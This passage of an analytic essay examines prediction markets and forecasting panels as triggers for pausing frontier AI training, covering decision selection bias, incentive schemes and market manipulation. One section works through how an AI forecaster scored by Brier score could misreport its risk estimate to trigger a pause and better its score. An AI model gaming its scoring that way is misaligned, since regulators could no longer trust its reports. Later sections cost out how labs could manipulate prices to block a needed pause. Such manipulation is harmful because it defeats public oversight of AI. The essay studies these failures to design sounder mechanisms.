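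The later experiment also tested the advice that regulators should gather their own information. Each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the asset's true value. Those who learned it made no errors, but traders behaved as if regulators *always* knew it. In the sessions where conversion raised the value, this misled uninformed regulators so often that the fixed trigger still did better overall. An AI regulator with occasional access to a lab might have the same problem if traders assumed she had seen everything.

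### Contracts that keep the risk visible

The most direct fix is to use a conditional market on the risk *without* a pause, which should trade at 12 cents and trigger the rule. However, the pause then cancels the bets the rule relied on, so traders who are sure that a pause is coming have nothing to gain from correcting a wrong price.

Birchler and Facchinetti suggest a contract that stays in force when the authority intervenes. It pays $1 if the feared event does not happen, but less if the authority has intervened. With no cut in the payout, the contract in the AI example would be worth 88 cents without a pause and 98 cents with one. If the exchange cut the payout to about 90 cents whenever there was a pause, the contract would be worth about 88 cents either way, because 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88. The price would then reflect the 12% risk whatever traders expected the regulator to do. However,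 setting the size of the cut requires an estimate of how much a pause reduces the risk, and supervisors have some experience of recapitalising banks but none of pausing frontier AI.

A second market, on whether the pause happens, also works in theory. In the first table, the chance of a pause still varies with the risk when the disaster contract stays at 5 cents. A pause contract at 20 cents indicates a risk of 6%, and one at 90 cents indicates 20%. Bond and colleagues prove that a market on the intervention lets even a poorly informed decision-maker act correctly if everyone can verify whether the intervention happened. The regulator would have to use both prices together, so the second market would not improve a rule based only on the disaster price. She would also need to know how much a pause reduces the risk.

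This fix worked less well in the laboratory. The ticket market almost eliminated errors for values between $3 and $5 when conversion raised the asset's value. But for values from $5.00 to $5.59, regulators still converted wrongly almost 40% of the time, and the average ticket cost 52 cents, a price from which they could learn very little. Davis and colleagues point out that the market was small and that each trader could buy or sell only one ticket. They also suggest a more basic problem, which is that ticket buyers are predicting what the regulator will do while she relies on their predictions to decide, so they have good reason to be unsure near the threshold. More traders might not remove that uncertainty.

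### Replacing the switch with a dial

A pause that is either on or off makes the contract's value jump, so two levels of risk can have the same price. Birchler and Facchinetti show that a graduated response can avoid this. In their example, a supervisor always halves a bank's chance of failure, and investors know it. If the bond price implies a 3% chance of failure, the supervisor can infer that the chance would be 6% without action, and halves it as investors expected.

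An AI regulator could tighten a limit on training gradually as the price rises from 4 to 6 cents, with a full pause at 6. Suppose a limit halfway to a full pause has half the effect of a full pause. If the risk without any limit is 12%, the price settles at about 5.3 cents and the limit is two-thirds of the way to a pause. If the risk is 20%, the price settles at 5.7 cents. Each level of risk now produces a different price, so the regulator can work out the risk from the price.

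But those two prices differ by only 0.4 cents, which has to represent eight percentage points of risk, so ordinary trading noise could hide the difference. A wider range, say from 2 to 10 cents, would spread the prices out, but it would restrict training at lower risks and delay a full pause until the danger was greater. Bond and colleagues prove that an authority committed to acting on one price alone must depart from its preferred decisions over a range at least as wide as the effect of intervening at the threshold. For a pause that cuts a 5% risk by five-sixths, that is about 4.2 percentage points.

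Graduation also fails when any action, however small, has a fixed downside, such as public criticism or panic among depositors. Birchler and Facchinetti find that the authority then waits and acts sharply, so the jump returns. Supporters want automatic rules because officials are reluctant to act, and that reluctance makes the price hard to read. Supervisors may not welcome automatic rules either, and one in Switzerland told Birchler and Facchinetti, "I do not need a spring gun."

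### Sumner's futures scheme

The economist Scott Sumner has proposed letting trades set policy directly, so that nobody has to interpret a price. His earlier version, from 1995, had the US Federal Reserve use the price of nominal GDP futures as a guide to policy, as he recalls in a Cato Unbound (2009) exchange. (Nominal GDP is total spending in the economy, not adjusted for inflation.) Bernanke and Woodford objected that this was circular. Woolsey (2013) explains that if the central bank mechanically changes the money supply whenever the futures price leaves its target, traders will keep the price on target. The bank then has no gap to respond to, even when the money supply should change.

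In the later scheme, the central bank fixes the futures price, for example at the level that implies 5% growth in spending, and trades with anyone at that price. Investors who expect less growth sell contracts, and their sales automatically increase the money supply. In an example on Econlib, investors who believe the economy needs a monetary base of $1.03 trillion keep selling until the base is close to that figure. Sumner writes in *NGDP futures targeting* that the market's job is to discover the right policy setting, since the price is already fixed. A Mercatus Center policy brief argues that this essentially solves the circularity problem, because investors and the central bank are no longer each looking to the other for direction.

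The logic holds, but a commenter under Sumner's *Noah Smith criticizes NGDP futures targeting* points out that if speculators expect the system to work perfectly, they expect no profit from trading, and without their trades the system does not work. Sumner accepts that the result would be approximate. He would call it a great success if the contract implied 5.0% growth and investors expected 4.8% or 5.2%.

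An AI version would have the regulator buy and sell disaster contracts at 5 cents, and tighten a limit on training as people bought. If traders thought the current risk was 12%, they would keep buying until the limit brought it down to 5%. The regulator would not have to read a price, but the scheme has other problems besides the lack of profit. It needs a limit that can vary smoothly, which a simple pause does not provide. It also treats 5% as a target, so if the risk were 1%, traders would sell and the regulator would loosen the limit until the risk rose to 5%. A target makes sense for a central bank that wants spending to grow at 5%, but nobody wants a 5% chance of disaster. The regulator would need a one-sided version in which sales could only undo earlier tightening. Anyone willing to lose money could also tighten or loosen the limit by trading.

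### Panels and AI forecasters

A forecasting panel has the same circularity problem. Bernanke and Woodford's analysis covers both professionals' published forecasts and forecasts that economists infer from asset prices. An honest panel that expects a pause will report a 2% risk, which is too low to trigger the pause. An AI evaluator that knows the rule will reason the same way.

Scoring can make matters worse if one forecaster's answer decides whether there is a pause. Suppose a single evaluator is rewarded by Brier score, where lower is better, and again faces risks of 12% without a pause and 2% with one. If it reports 5%, there is no pause and its expected score is 0.111. If it reports 5.1%, the pause makes a disaster unlikely and its expected score improves to 0.021. Even if the risk were only 3% without a pause and 0.5% with one, reporting 5.1% would give it an expected score of 0.007,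 compared with 0.029 for an honest report of 3%. The incentive is weaker in a panel of twenty people that uses the median, because each forecaster has much less influence.

Asking for the risk on the assumption that no pause occurs works better with panels than with markets, because a regulator can pay forecasters a fee that they keep even if a pause follows. Abaluck's evaluators would already make forecasts of this kind. But if the panel estimates a 12% risk and the regulator orders a pause, nobody will see what would have happened without it. She can score the panel only when she did not act, which is mostly when it saw little danger.

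She can also ask the panel directly what the risk would be with a pause, instead of inferring it from a second market. A graduated response works with any forecast, and her own information is as useful alongside a panel as alongside a price. The adjustable payout and Sumner's scheme do not work with a panel, because both depend on trades.

Even when a question is well phrased, the same problem can return if forecasters start from a market price. Suppose a bot estimates the risk of disaster without a pause at 5% because the disaster contract trades at 5 cents. That price already reflects the expected pause. The bot's developers would have to give it the chance of a pause as well, or leave the price out of its instructions.

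## Do conditional markets show what an action would cause?

A comparison trigger needs one forecast of the risk if governments pause AI training and another of the risk if they do not. But the price in a conditional market on a pause reflects the risk traders expect in cases where a pause actually happens. Those cases may be unusually dangerous, so a pause that reduces risk can appear to increase it.

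Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is in a bad state, where the risk of an AI disaster within a year is 30% without a pause in training and 10% with one. Otherwise it is in a good state, where the risk is 1% without a pause and 0.5% with one. Traders know these figures but not which state the world is in. The regulator sees confidential test results from the labs and pauses training 90% of the time in the bad state and 10% of the time in the good state.

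A pause then happens in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of cases, and about 69% of those cases are bad worlds. Only 2.7% of the cases without a pause are bad worlds. The two conditional prices should therefore be

risk given a pause = 0.69 × 10% + 0.31 × 0.5% ≈ 7.1%

risk given no pause = 0.027 × 30% + 0.973 × 1% ≈ 1.8%

Traders are right that disasters would follow pauses more often. But if the regulator paused in every world, the risk would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%, and if she never paused, it would be 6.8%. A pause therefore lowers the risk by 4.4 points, while someone who read the difference in prices as the effect of a pause would conclude that it adds 5.3. A comparison trigger that relied on those prices would let training continue.

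*Decision selection bias* is the difference between the outcome expected when an action is observed and the outcome the action would cause. It arises when the regulator decides using information that the price doesn't reflect, so it grows as the regulator's private information improves. In the table, a regulator who is right 70% of the time pauses in 70% of bad worlds and 30% of good ones.

| How often the regulator is right | Price with a pause | Price without a pause | Apparent effect of a pause |
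|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 2.4% | 6.8% | Lowers the risk by 4.4 points |
| 60% | 3.1% | 5.1% | Lowers the risk by about 2 points |
| 70% | 4.0% | 3.8% | Raises the risk by 0.2 points |
| 90% | 7.1% | 1.8% | Raises the risk by 5.3 points |

Panels and AI evaluators can make the same error if the question is loosely worded. One of Abaluck's example questions assumes that OpenAI releases a future model without enhanced biological safeguards. A lab is more likely to do that if its tests suggest the model is harmless, so an evaluator could correctly estimate a low risk for such a release even if the risk would be much higher when the release was forced. To avoid the error, evaluators would have to be asked what would happen if someone imposed the release regardless of the test results.

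### The coin market

In 2025 the blogger Dynomight described a market in which traders would knowingly pay more for the worse of two options. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, then built it. Hanson quotes the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B is rigged to land on the same side every time, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Traders would learn which side it was 24 hours before the markets closed. The organiser would then flip whichever coin had the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it landed heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

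Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point, but coin B traded at $0.90. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* points out that if you replace "coin" with "policy" and "flip" with "observe outcomes", the example is close to how futarchy's supporters recommend using conditional markets.

The price makes sense once refunds are taken into account. Someone who buys a coin B contract receives $1 if the coin always lands heads. If it always lands tails, she will probably get her money back, because other traders will sell when they learn the truth and the organiser will flip coin A instead. Let *q* be the chance of a refund if coin B is bad. At a price of *x*, she breaks even when

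*x* = 0.59 + 0.41 × *q* × *x*, which gives *x* = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41*q*)

The contract is worth 59 cents if there is no chance of a refund and the full dollar if a refund is certain. A price of 90 cents implies that traders put the chance of a refund at about 84%. Even a 5% chance would have lifted coin B's price above coin A's.

Continued AI training resembles coin B if its danger is uncertain. Traders who bet that training is safe expect that if worrying evidence turns up, the regulator will pause training and the exchange will refund them. So they can offer a price that makes training look safer than it is.

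Bailey's market gave sensible prices at the close because everyone knew the truth about coin B by then, so Dynomight proposed a second version. Every day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, and a 2 reveals the truth about coin B. The market is equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out, so *q* is one half and coin B is worth about 74 cents until one of those numbers comes up. If the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the organiser would also have flipped coin B instead of a coin with a 73% chance of heads, lowering the chance by 14 points.

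### Hanson's defence

Hanson agrees that prices in both coin markets are heavily biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He has known of the problem since at least 1999, when he raised it in a talk. But he argues that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. If nothing new arrives between the price and the decision, traders learn nothing from the decision.

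Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only the range of share prices that might follow from each choice, while the board knows the exact figures and picks the choice with the higher price. Given what the speculators know, dismissal is better, but the conditional prices favour keeping the chief executive. Hanson built this example as a worst case, and he found that such reversals were rare when he varied the relationship between the two share prices. The pause example suggests they could be more common in AI regulation, where the regulator may hold confidential test results and acts mainly when the danger is high.

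Hanson would prefer to get the missing information into the price, which could happen if officials published what they know or if people with access to it traded. If lab inspectors traded in the pause example, their bets in a bad world would push the prices towards 10% with a pause and 30% without, and the comparison would be correct. But the public might object to inspectors profiting from confidential tests. Hanson would also accept a rule that bases the decision directly on market prices, so that officials' private information can affect the decision only through trading.

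Timing also matters. Hanson would announce the decision shortly beforehand, measure prices over a short, known period, and pay traders more for information just before that period so that news comes out early. The example rule for AI conflicts with this because it waits for four weeks of high prices. A lab could publish an alarming test result during those weeks, so a trader in the first week has to allow for the decision being based on information she has not seen.

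For decisions with no fixed date, as in the second coin market, Hanson would hold a separate market just before each possible decision and include waiting as an option. An AI regulator could do this weekly, with one price for pausing now and another for waiting and reconsidering next week. Each market would need enough traders to produce a reliable price quickly, which would be difficult for contracts on AI disasters.

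Hanson's other remedy is to make some decisions at random. In an older version, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Bets that count only when the coin is flipped show what the policy would cause, because the result of the flip doesn't depend on the state of the world. Hanson now thinks adopting policies at random is too expensive, and suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept.

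A commenter on the essay asks whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. In the pause example they would. If a lottery cancelled 5% of the regulator's pauses, the cancelled pauses would make up 1.3% of all cases, while she would choose not to pause in 74%. The ordinary price without a pause would rise only from 1.8% to 2.1%. A contract that counted only when the lottery cancelled a pause would trade at 21%, and comparing that with the 7.1% risk under a pause would correctly show that pausing has a large benefit. But the exchange would refund that contract almost 99% of the time. Hanson's simpler version works when market prices have already made a change almost certain, because nearly every rejection is then random.

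### When the market itself decides

Critics replied in 2026 that putting the market in charge does not remove the bias. The bias can arise even without an official who has secret information, because each trader has only part of the information and can learn from the market's decision. Suppose a trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it only if the final price is above 50 cents. If the flip goes ahead, other traders probably had more favourable evidence about the coin than she did, so she should bid more than 40 cents.

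The critics' main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slight harm. But if traders expect a market to approve such spending only when the economy is strong, they will forecast high welfare given approval, and the market will approve it. Conversely, traders take approval of a bailout as a sign of crisis, so the market may reject a bailout that would help.

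An AI pause is more like the bailout. Suppose traders believe that the market would trigger a pause only if others had found evidence of danger, and so put the risk given a pause at 7.1%. If they also expect no pause, the price without one is the average risk, 6.8%. Because 6.8% is lower, training continues, the exchange refunds every bet on what a pause would do, and no one learns that a pause would have reduced the risk to 2.4%.

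A wealthy trader who knew the true figures could profit by correcting such a belief, although the critics say that nobody can. She could sell pause contracts at around 7 cents until the price fell below 6.8. The pause would then go ahead, and the contracts she had sold would be worth only 2.4 cents. But a small trader could not move the price that far, and even a wealthy one would have to be confident that nobody else had worse news. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how widely information is spread among traders and how much money they have. Hanson says that theory can only partly answer such questions, and he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

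The critics also doubt that a little randomness would help. If a coin toss made 5% of the decisions in the pause example and the regulator made the rest, the ordinary conditional prices would be 6.6% with a pause and 2.0% without, which would still wrongly favour not pausing. More than half of the decisions would have to be random before the prices favoured a pause. A smaller share would be enough only if the exchange refunded every bet on a decision that wasn't random, and traders would then be tying up money in contracts that would almost always be refunded.

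### Alexander's second layer of markets

Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026) proposes a second set of markets that forecast the first set's prices on the day before the decision. His example is an American presidential election with a 25% chance that someone strikes oil, which would raise economic growth and make a Republican victory more likely. Whether or not anyone does, growth would be three points higher under the Democrats. Ordinary conditional markets show an advantage of only 1.4 points, because Republicans tend to win when oil is found.

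By election eve, everyone knows whether there is oil. If there is, the conditional prices are 10% growth under the Democrats and 7% under the Republicans. If there is not, they are 5% and 2%. Today's forecast of those prices would average 6.25% for the Democrats and 3.25% for the Republicans, which gives the correct three-point difference. Bets on these forecasts pay out whoever wins, since both conditional markets have a price on election eve.

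The method also works in the pause example if traders learn the state of the world before the regulator decides. The price without a pause will be 30% in a bad world and 1% in a good one, so its expected value today is 6.8%, compared with 2.4% for the price with a pause. But if the test results stay confidential until the decision, the prices just before it will still be 7.1% and 1.8%, and the second layer will predict those misleading numbers.

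Alexander acknowledges that hidden information can make the method fail. Voters might each notice that their own finances are improving before any statistic shows it, and vote accordingly. The method also has trouble with the second coin market, which can close without warning. A forecast of coin B's closing price would be about 67 cents, closer to the truth than 74 but still higher than the 60 cents for coin A. An emergency pause also has no date set in advance, and a regulator who did know the date could wait until just before it and read the conditional prices directly. The second layer of markets, which forecasts those prices, is more useful for planning, such as when a legislature wants to know a year ahead whether pauses are likely to help.

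### Traders who gain from the worse choice

Refunds can also give traders a reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010, and *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader before the market closes agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, the market cancels the bets on solar, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar. She then expects a reward of 2/9 of a unit for correcting the solar forecast, and the company makes the worse investment.

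A comparison trigger for AI could reward the same trick. Suppose market prices imply a disaster risk of 2% without a pause and 3% with one, and a trader learns that the risk without a pause is really 12%. If she buys no-pause contracts until their price reaches 12 cents, a pause looks safer, the rule imposes one, and the exchange refunds her, so she can profit only if training continues. She can keep it going by also bidding the price of the pause contract up to 20 cents. The no-pause contracts she bought for between 2 and 12 cents are then worth 12 cents each, and the exchange refunds her false bids on the pause.

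The trick is hardest to stop when she trades last. If she traded earlier, others could see that 20% was implausible and sell, which would make the pause the favoured option again. But they would have little reason to sell unless they thought the pause might happen, because if it didn't, the exchange would refund them too.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision maker always picks the option with the best market forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty every trader's best policy. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* to every decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about what a pause would do, and the rule will certainly not pause, no observed outcome can show which of them is right. Any payment scheme then gives both traders the same expected reward for the same report, so it cannot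 make honesty strictly the best policy for both.

### Paying more for the unlikely option

Honest incentives are possible if every option keeps some chance of selection. Chen and colleagues show how to create them by dividing each payment by the probability of the option that the decision-maker selects. If *d* is that probability and *s* is the ordinary score for a forecast, the trader receives *s*/*d* when the decision-maker selects the option and nothing when she does not. Her expected payment is

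*d* × *s*/*d* = *s*

The probability cancels out, so the trader has no reason to influence the choice. A correction worth $10 in an ordinary market pays about $10.10 on an option with a 99% chance of selection, and $1,000 on an option with a 1% chance. Losses scale the same way, so a trader who makes the forecast worse on the 1% option could owe 100 times as much as in an ordinary market.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns this scheme into contracts that traders can buy. If the rule has a 1% chance of letting training continue, and the risk of disaster in that case is 12%, a contract that pays $100 when both happen is worth 0.01 × 0.12 × $100 = 12 cents. Buyers get no refund if the pause goes ahead. They pay in advance, so they can't lose more than the purchase price, and nobody has to collect debts from them later.

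The same weighting removes decision selection bias. Suppose the organiser of the coin market flips the coin with the higher price 99% of the time and the other coin 1% of the time, and scales the payments accordingly. If coin B always lands heads, its contract is worth $1 on average whichever coin has the higher price. If it always lands tails, the contract is worth nothing, and the buyer no longer gets a refund. Coin B's price should therefore be 59 cents, one cent less than coin A's. Survey statisticians similarly give extra weight to people their sample was unlikely to include.

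A regulator could keep her test results secret if she used them to set a stated probability of a pause and then drew lots. Suppose the chance of a pause were 90% in bad worlds and 10% in good ones. If the exchange divided each payment by the probability of the decision drawn, the prices would be the correct 2.4% and 6.8%. But if she used her judgment instead and was right 90% of the time, nobody would know the correct probability to divide by.

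The theory assumes that traders care only about expected profit and have no outside stake in the decision. It also covers only traders who consider one prediction at a time. Someone who plans to trade again may still gain by misleading others and correcting their mistakes later. The assumption about expected profit is hard to meet here, because the 12-cent contract pays out only about once in 830 cases. A cautious trader may refuse it even at a fair price, and the $100 payout may be hard to collect or of little use during an AI disaster.

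### What random inaction means in an emergency

Under such a rule, a regulator who learned that the world was in a bad state would sometimes have to let training continue because of a lottery result. In that state, each cancelled pause raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 30%. Making cancellation rarer reduces this danger but increases the payments, as the table shows.

| Chance that the lottery cancels a needed pause | Disaster risk added in a bad world | Payment multiple if training continues |
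|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 percentage points | 10 |
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 20 |
| 1% | 0.2 percentage points | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 percentage points | 1,000 |

A sponsor has to guarantee these payments. If the sponsor could lose at most $100,000 in an ordinary market, giving an option a 1% chance of being chosen would raise the possible loss to $10 million, and a 0.1% chance would raise it to $100 million. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest chance a sponsor can afford to give an option by dividing the largest possible loss in an ordinary market by the sponsor's budget. Any remaining probability can go to the option with the best forecast.

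The lottery must also trigger some unnecessary pauses, because a pause must remain possible when the forecast favours continuing. If the regulator applied the rule every week, a 1% chance of an unnecessary pause would produce one about every two years. Hanson considers it less harmful to reject changes at random than to make them at random, which is sensible for ordinary legislation. For an emergency pause the reverse is probably true, since an unnecessary pause wastes money and a missing one could lead to deaths. A legislature could make unnecessary pauses more likely than cancelled ones, because the theory requires only that both be possible. It could not save money by limiting random pauses to one day, since traders would then forecast the effect of a one-day pause.

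The public might not tolerate a government that ran the lottery honestly. Chen and colleagues doubt that even a project manager choosing between two software developers would run one honestly, and call it "simply not credible" that a manager would knowingly risk hiring the slower developer. A minister with evidence of a 30% chance of disaster would be under far more pressure to overrule the lottery. If traders expected that, they would treat the chance of continued training as zero and lose their incentive to be honest.

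Randomisation is easier to defend for an audit. A regulator could publicly justify skipping one audit in 20, especially if she could still order the skipped audit in response to new evidence. The forecasts would then show how much audits reduce the risk, but not whether a pause would do better.

Chen and colleagues also suggest asking one expert for a recommendation and paying her according to the result, an alternative that needs no lottery. Suppose a government promises the expert $1 million if no disaster happens within a year. In the pause example, her expected payment is $976,000 if she recommends a pause and $932,000 if she recommends continued training, so she should recommend the pause. She would also recommend a pause that lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a point, unless her payment accounted for the downsides of pausing. The larger drawback is that the method relies on one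 person, so it loses the main benefit of a market, which is combining what many people know.

### Forecasting a stand-in outcome

A regulator could also avoid the lottery by asking forecasters to predict something she will observe whether or not she orders a pause. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest using the decision-maker's own private evidence. Forecasters predict what her evidence will show, she scores them against it, and she then chooses the best option without randomizing. Their pay depends on her evidence, not her choice, so they gain nothing by steering the choice.

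Suppose the regulator's confidential test gives an alarm two-thirds of the time in a bad world and one-third of the time in a good one. (Wang and Pfeiffer use the same error rates in their simulations.) If forecasters think there is a 20% chance of a bad world, they should put the chance of an alarm at

0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 40%

The regulator can infer a 20% chance of a bad world from a 40% forecast of an alarm, then combine that 20% with the actual test result. If the alarm forecast rises to 50%, the implied chance of a bad world is also 50%. A one-point error in the alarm forecast therefore causes a three-point error in the estimated chance of a bad world, so the regulator needs very precise forecasts when the test is unreliable.

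If the regulator has no evidence of her own, she can pay one adviser a share of the benefits from a good decision and use the adviser's evidence as the stand-in. Another version asks two people for their evidence, rewards them for agreeing, and uses their past answers to penalize blind agreement. Both fail if the people supplying evidence collude with the forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version in which the decision-maker has her own evidence on simulated learning agents, which performed nearly as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's information.

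That result will be hard to transfer to AI disasters. In the simulations, the decision-maker saw how each choice turned out, so over many rounds she could learn to turn forecasts into good choices. A regulator would have to know the safety test's error rates in advance, but these disasters have never happened, so nobody has measured how often a test gives an alarm before one. The mechanism also assumes that, given the truth, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. Safety testers often use similar methods, so a forecaster could score well by predicting a flaw in the regulator's test. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, since it rewards forecasters for matching another team's mistakes.

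The stand-in, a forecast of a test result, suits a threshold trigger because it pays out within weeks, involves no refunds and does not require anyone to decide by lottery whether training continues. It is much less suited to a comparison trigger, which would need evidence about each option. A lab can test a model for signs that further training is dangerous, but no test run beforehand shows how much a pause would help. The regulator would still have to work that out from her own understanding of what companies would do during and after the pause.

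## Can interested parties manipulate the trigger?

Anyone who would lose money from a pause in AI training has a reason to keep the forecast below the threshold, and anyone who would gain from one has a reason to push it above. The large AI companies have the motive and the money to manipulate the forecast. Contracts on an AI disaster may also have few traders, which could make the price easier to move. Manipulation is profitable if moving the price costs less than the manipulator gains from causing or preventing a pause, and the price stays moved long enough to affect the trigger.

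### What it costs to move a price

The cost is easiest to work out in a market run by an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Hanson designed the best-known one. It counts the "yes" contracts (*Y*) and "no" contracts (*N*) that it has sold, and sets the price of "yes" at

price = e^(*Y*/*b*) / (e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))

The sponsor chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. What traders have paid in rises in step with *b* × ln(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*)). Someone who wants a lower price buys "no" contracts, which leaves *Y* unchanged. To take the price from *p* down to *p*′, the sum in brackets has to grow by a factor of *p*/*p*′, so the buyer pays

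*b* × ln(*p*/*p*′)

Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 12%, traders expect no pause, and a lab wants to push the price from 12% to 4%. The lab must stake *b* × ln 3, or about $1.1 million if the market's liquidity parameter *b* is $1 million. It makes $87,000 in a year without a disaster, which is 88% likely, and loses the whole stake in a year with one. Its expected loss is only about $55,000.

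| Aim | True risk | Price after the trade | Cash staked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a needed pause | 12% | 4% | $1.1 million | $55,000 |
| Block it as cheaply as possible | 12% | 4.9% | $900,000 | $39,000 |
| Block it when the danger is greater | 20% | 4% | $1.6 million | $176,000 |
| Cause a needless pause | 1% | 6% | $52,000 | $33,000 |

If a pause would cost a large lab $100 million, the $55,000 is less than a thousandth of what the lab stands to save. The sponsor could make manipulation more expensive by raising *b*, but its own possible loss would rise in proportion. To raise the lab's expected loss to $100 million, the sponsor would have to set *b* at about $1.8 billion. A sponsor that opened the market at 12% could then lose $3.8 billion if the disaster happened.

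The example rule also makes blocking a pause easier than it looks. The price has to stay above 5% for four weeks, so a lab needs to push it below that level only briefly, once every 27 days or so. Thirteen or fourteen dips a year, at $39,000 each, would cost it little more than half a million dollars. (A rule that used the average price over the period would be harder to defeat, as a later section explains.)

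Causing a needless pause takes far less money, because "yes" contracts on an unlikely event are cheap. A lab that had fallen behind might want its rivals stopped, and so might an investor who had bet against AI shares. The buyer would have to keep the price up for four weeks, but other traders may do little to push it back down, since betting against a slightly overpriced contract can return less than a bank account.

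A conditional market can let a trader raise a false alarm for free. Suppose a pause is triggered when the market's estimate of the risk without a pause gets too high, and the exchange refunds all bets if a pause happens. A trader can buy until the price triggers a pause, then get her money back. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes this as manipulation that is costless after the fact. A lab that pushes the price down to avoid a pause gets no refund if it succeeds, because its bets stand when training continues.

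### What happened when people tried

These sums leave out other traders, who may notice a wrong price and trade against it, as early laboratory work suggested they would. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006. Traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half were told one of the two wrong amounts and half were told the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also earned a bonus for a higher median price. The others knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it, so the attempts at manipulation failed.

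In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea and Porter (2008) added observers who could see the prices but not trade, and gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast. Those traders tried to distort prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. But in both experiments, a manipulator who traded at a bad price lost some of her own earnings.

Deck and colleagues removed that restraint. In each three-minute round, eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the market and bet on the outcome. Sixteen of the 20 rounds also included a manipulator who knew the true value, held a third of all the money and earned nothing from trading. Her pay depended only on how much the forecasters bet on the wrong outcome.

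In two sessions without manipulators, the average price correlated at 0.69 and 0.59 with the price that the traders' combined clues justified. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Experienced forecasters did no better than chance, and beginners tended to bet on the wrong outcome. The manipulators even made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds.

This was one session with eight traders, and Deck and colleagues deliberately designed it to favour the manipulator. But a large AI lab would have similar advantages, since it would know more than the market, have more money than most traders and care little about a trading loss.

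In the experiment, manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, so the orders still waiting to trade remained informative. The forecasters who earned the most watched whether waiting buyers outnumbered waiting sellers. A regulator could do the same, but manipulators could then start placing misleading orders too.

Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even when no one has manipulated the market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* that managers who merely suspected manipulation made too little use of prices and chose worse policies. An automatic rule would not underuse prices out of suspicion, but it also could not discount a suspicious price. If the trigger were a default that a minister could override, a lab that wanted training to continue could simply tell the minister that someone had rigged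 the market.

### Election markets

Real election markets have mostly recovered quickly from apparent manipulation. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined two apparent attacks on the exchange TradeSports in 2004. On 15 October, one trader's sales drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Within minutes of the last sale, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. The effect of a 13-point fall the month before took about 45 minutes to fade.

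Rhode and Strumpf found 46 newspaper accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing in the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party agents bet openly. The sham bets and bluffs hardly moved the odds. After accusations of outright manipulation, the odds usually returned to near their old level within days, though more slowly in local races.

One of the two economists also made 11 trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the side. He spent $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, half of a trade's effect on the price disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. When he traded in two related markets at once, as someone with real news would, the effect lasted about a day.

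Even a brief distortion may achieve what the manipulator wants. The October attack on Bush's price took about $20,000 and was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If a trigger requires the price to stay above a threshold for four weeks, a three-minute spike would not set it off, but a three-minute dip could restart the four-week count.

A richer trader held a price for longer in 2012. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses records of every trade in that year's presidential election market on the exchange Intrade. One account supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks, and lost almost $6.9 million in all. On election day, its large standing orders kept Barack Obama's price at about 70 for several hours, while his price on a rival exchange, Betfair,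 moved with the news. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening, then withdrew at about 9 p.m., just as voting ended in the last swing state. Obama's Intrade price then jumped to Betfair's level.

Rothschild and Sethi think the most likely aim was to keep up donations, morale and turnout among Romney's supporters. They cannot rule out an honest belief that Romney was underpriced, but anyone who believed this could have bought Romney contracts for less on Betfair. Betfair's prices made the distortion visible, but it persisted, partly because traders could not get new money onto Intrade at short notice.

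### A distortion that lasted two months

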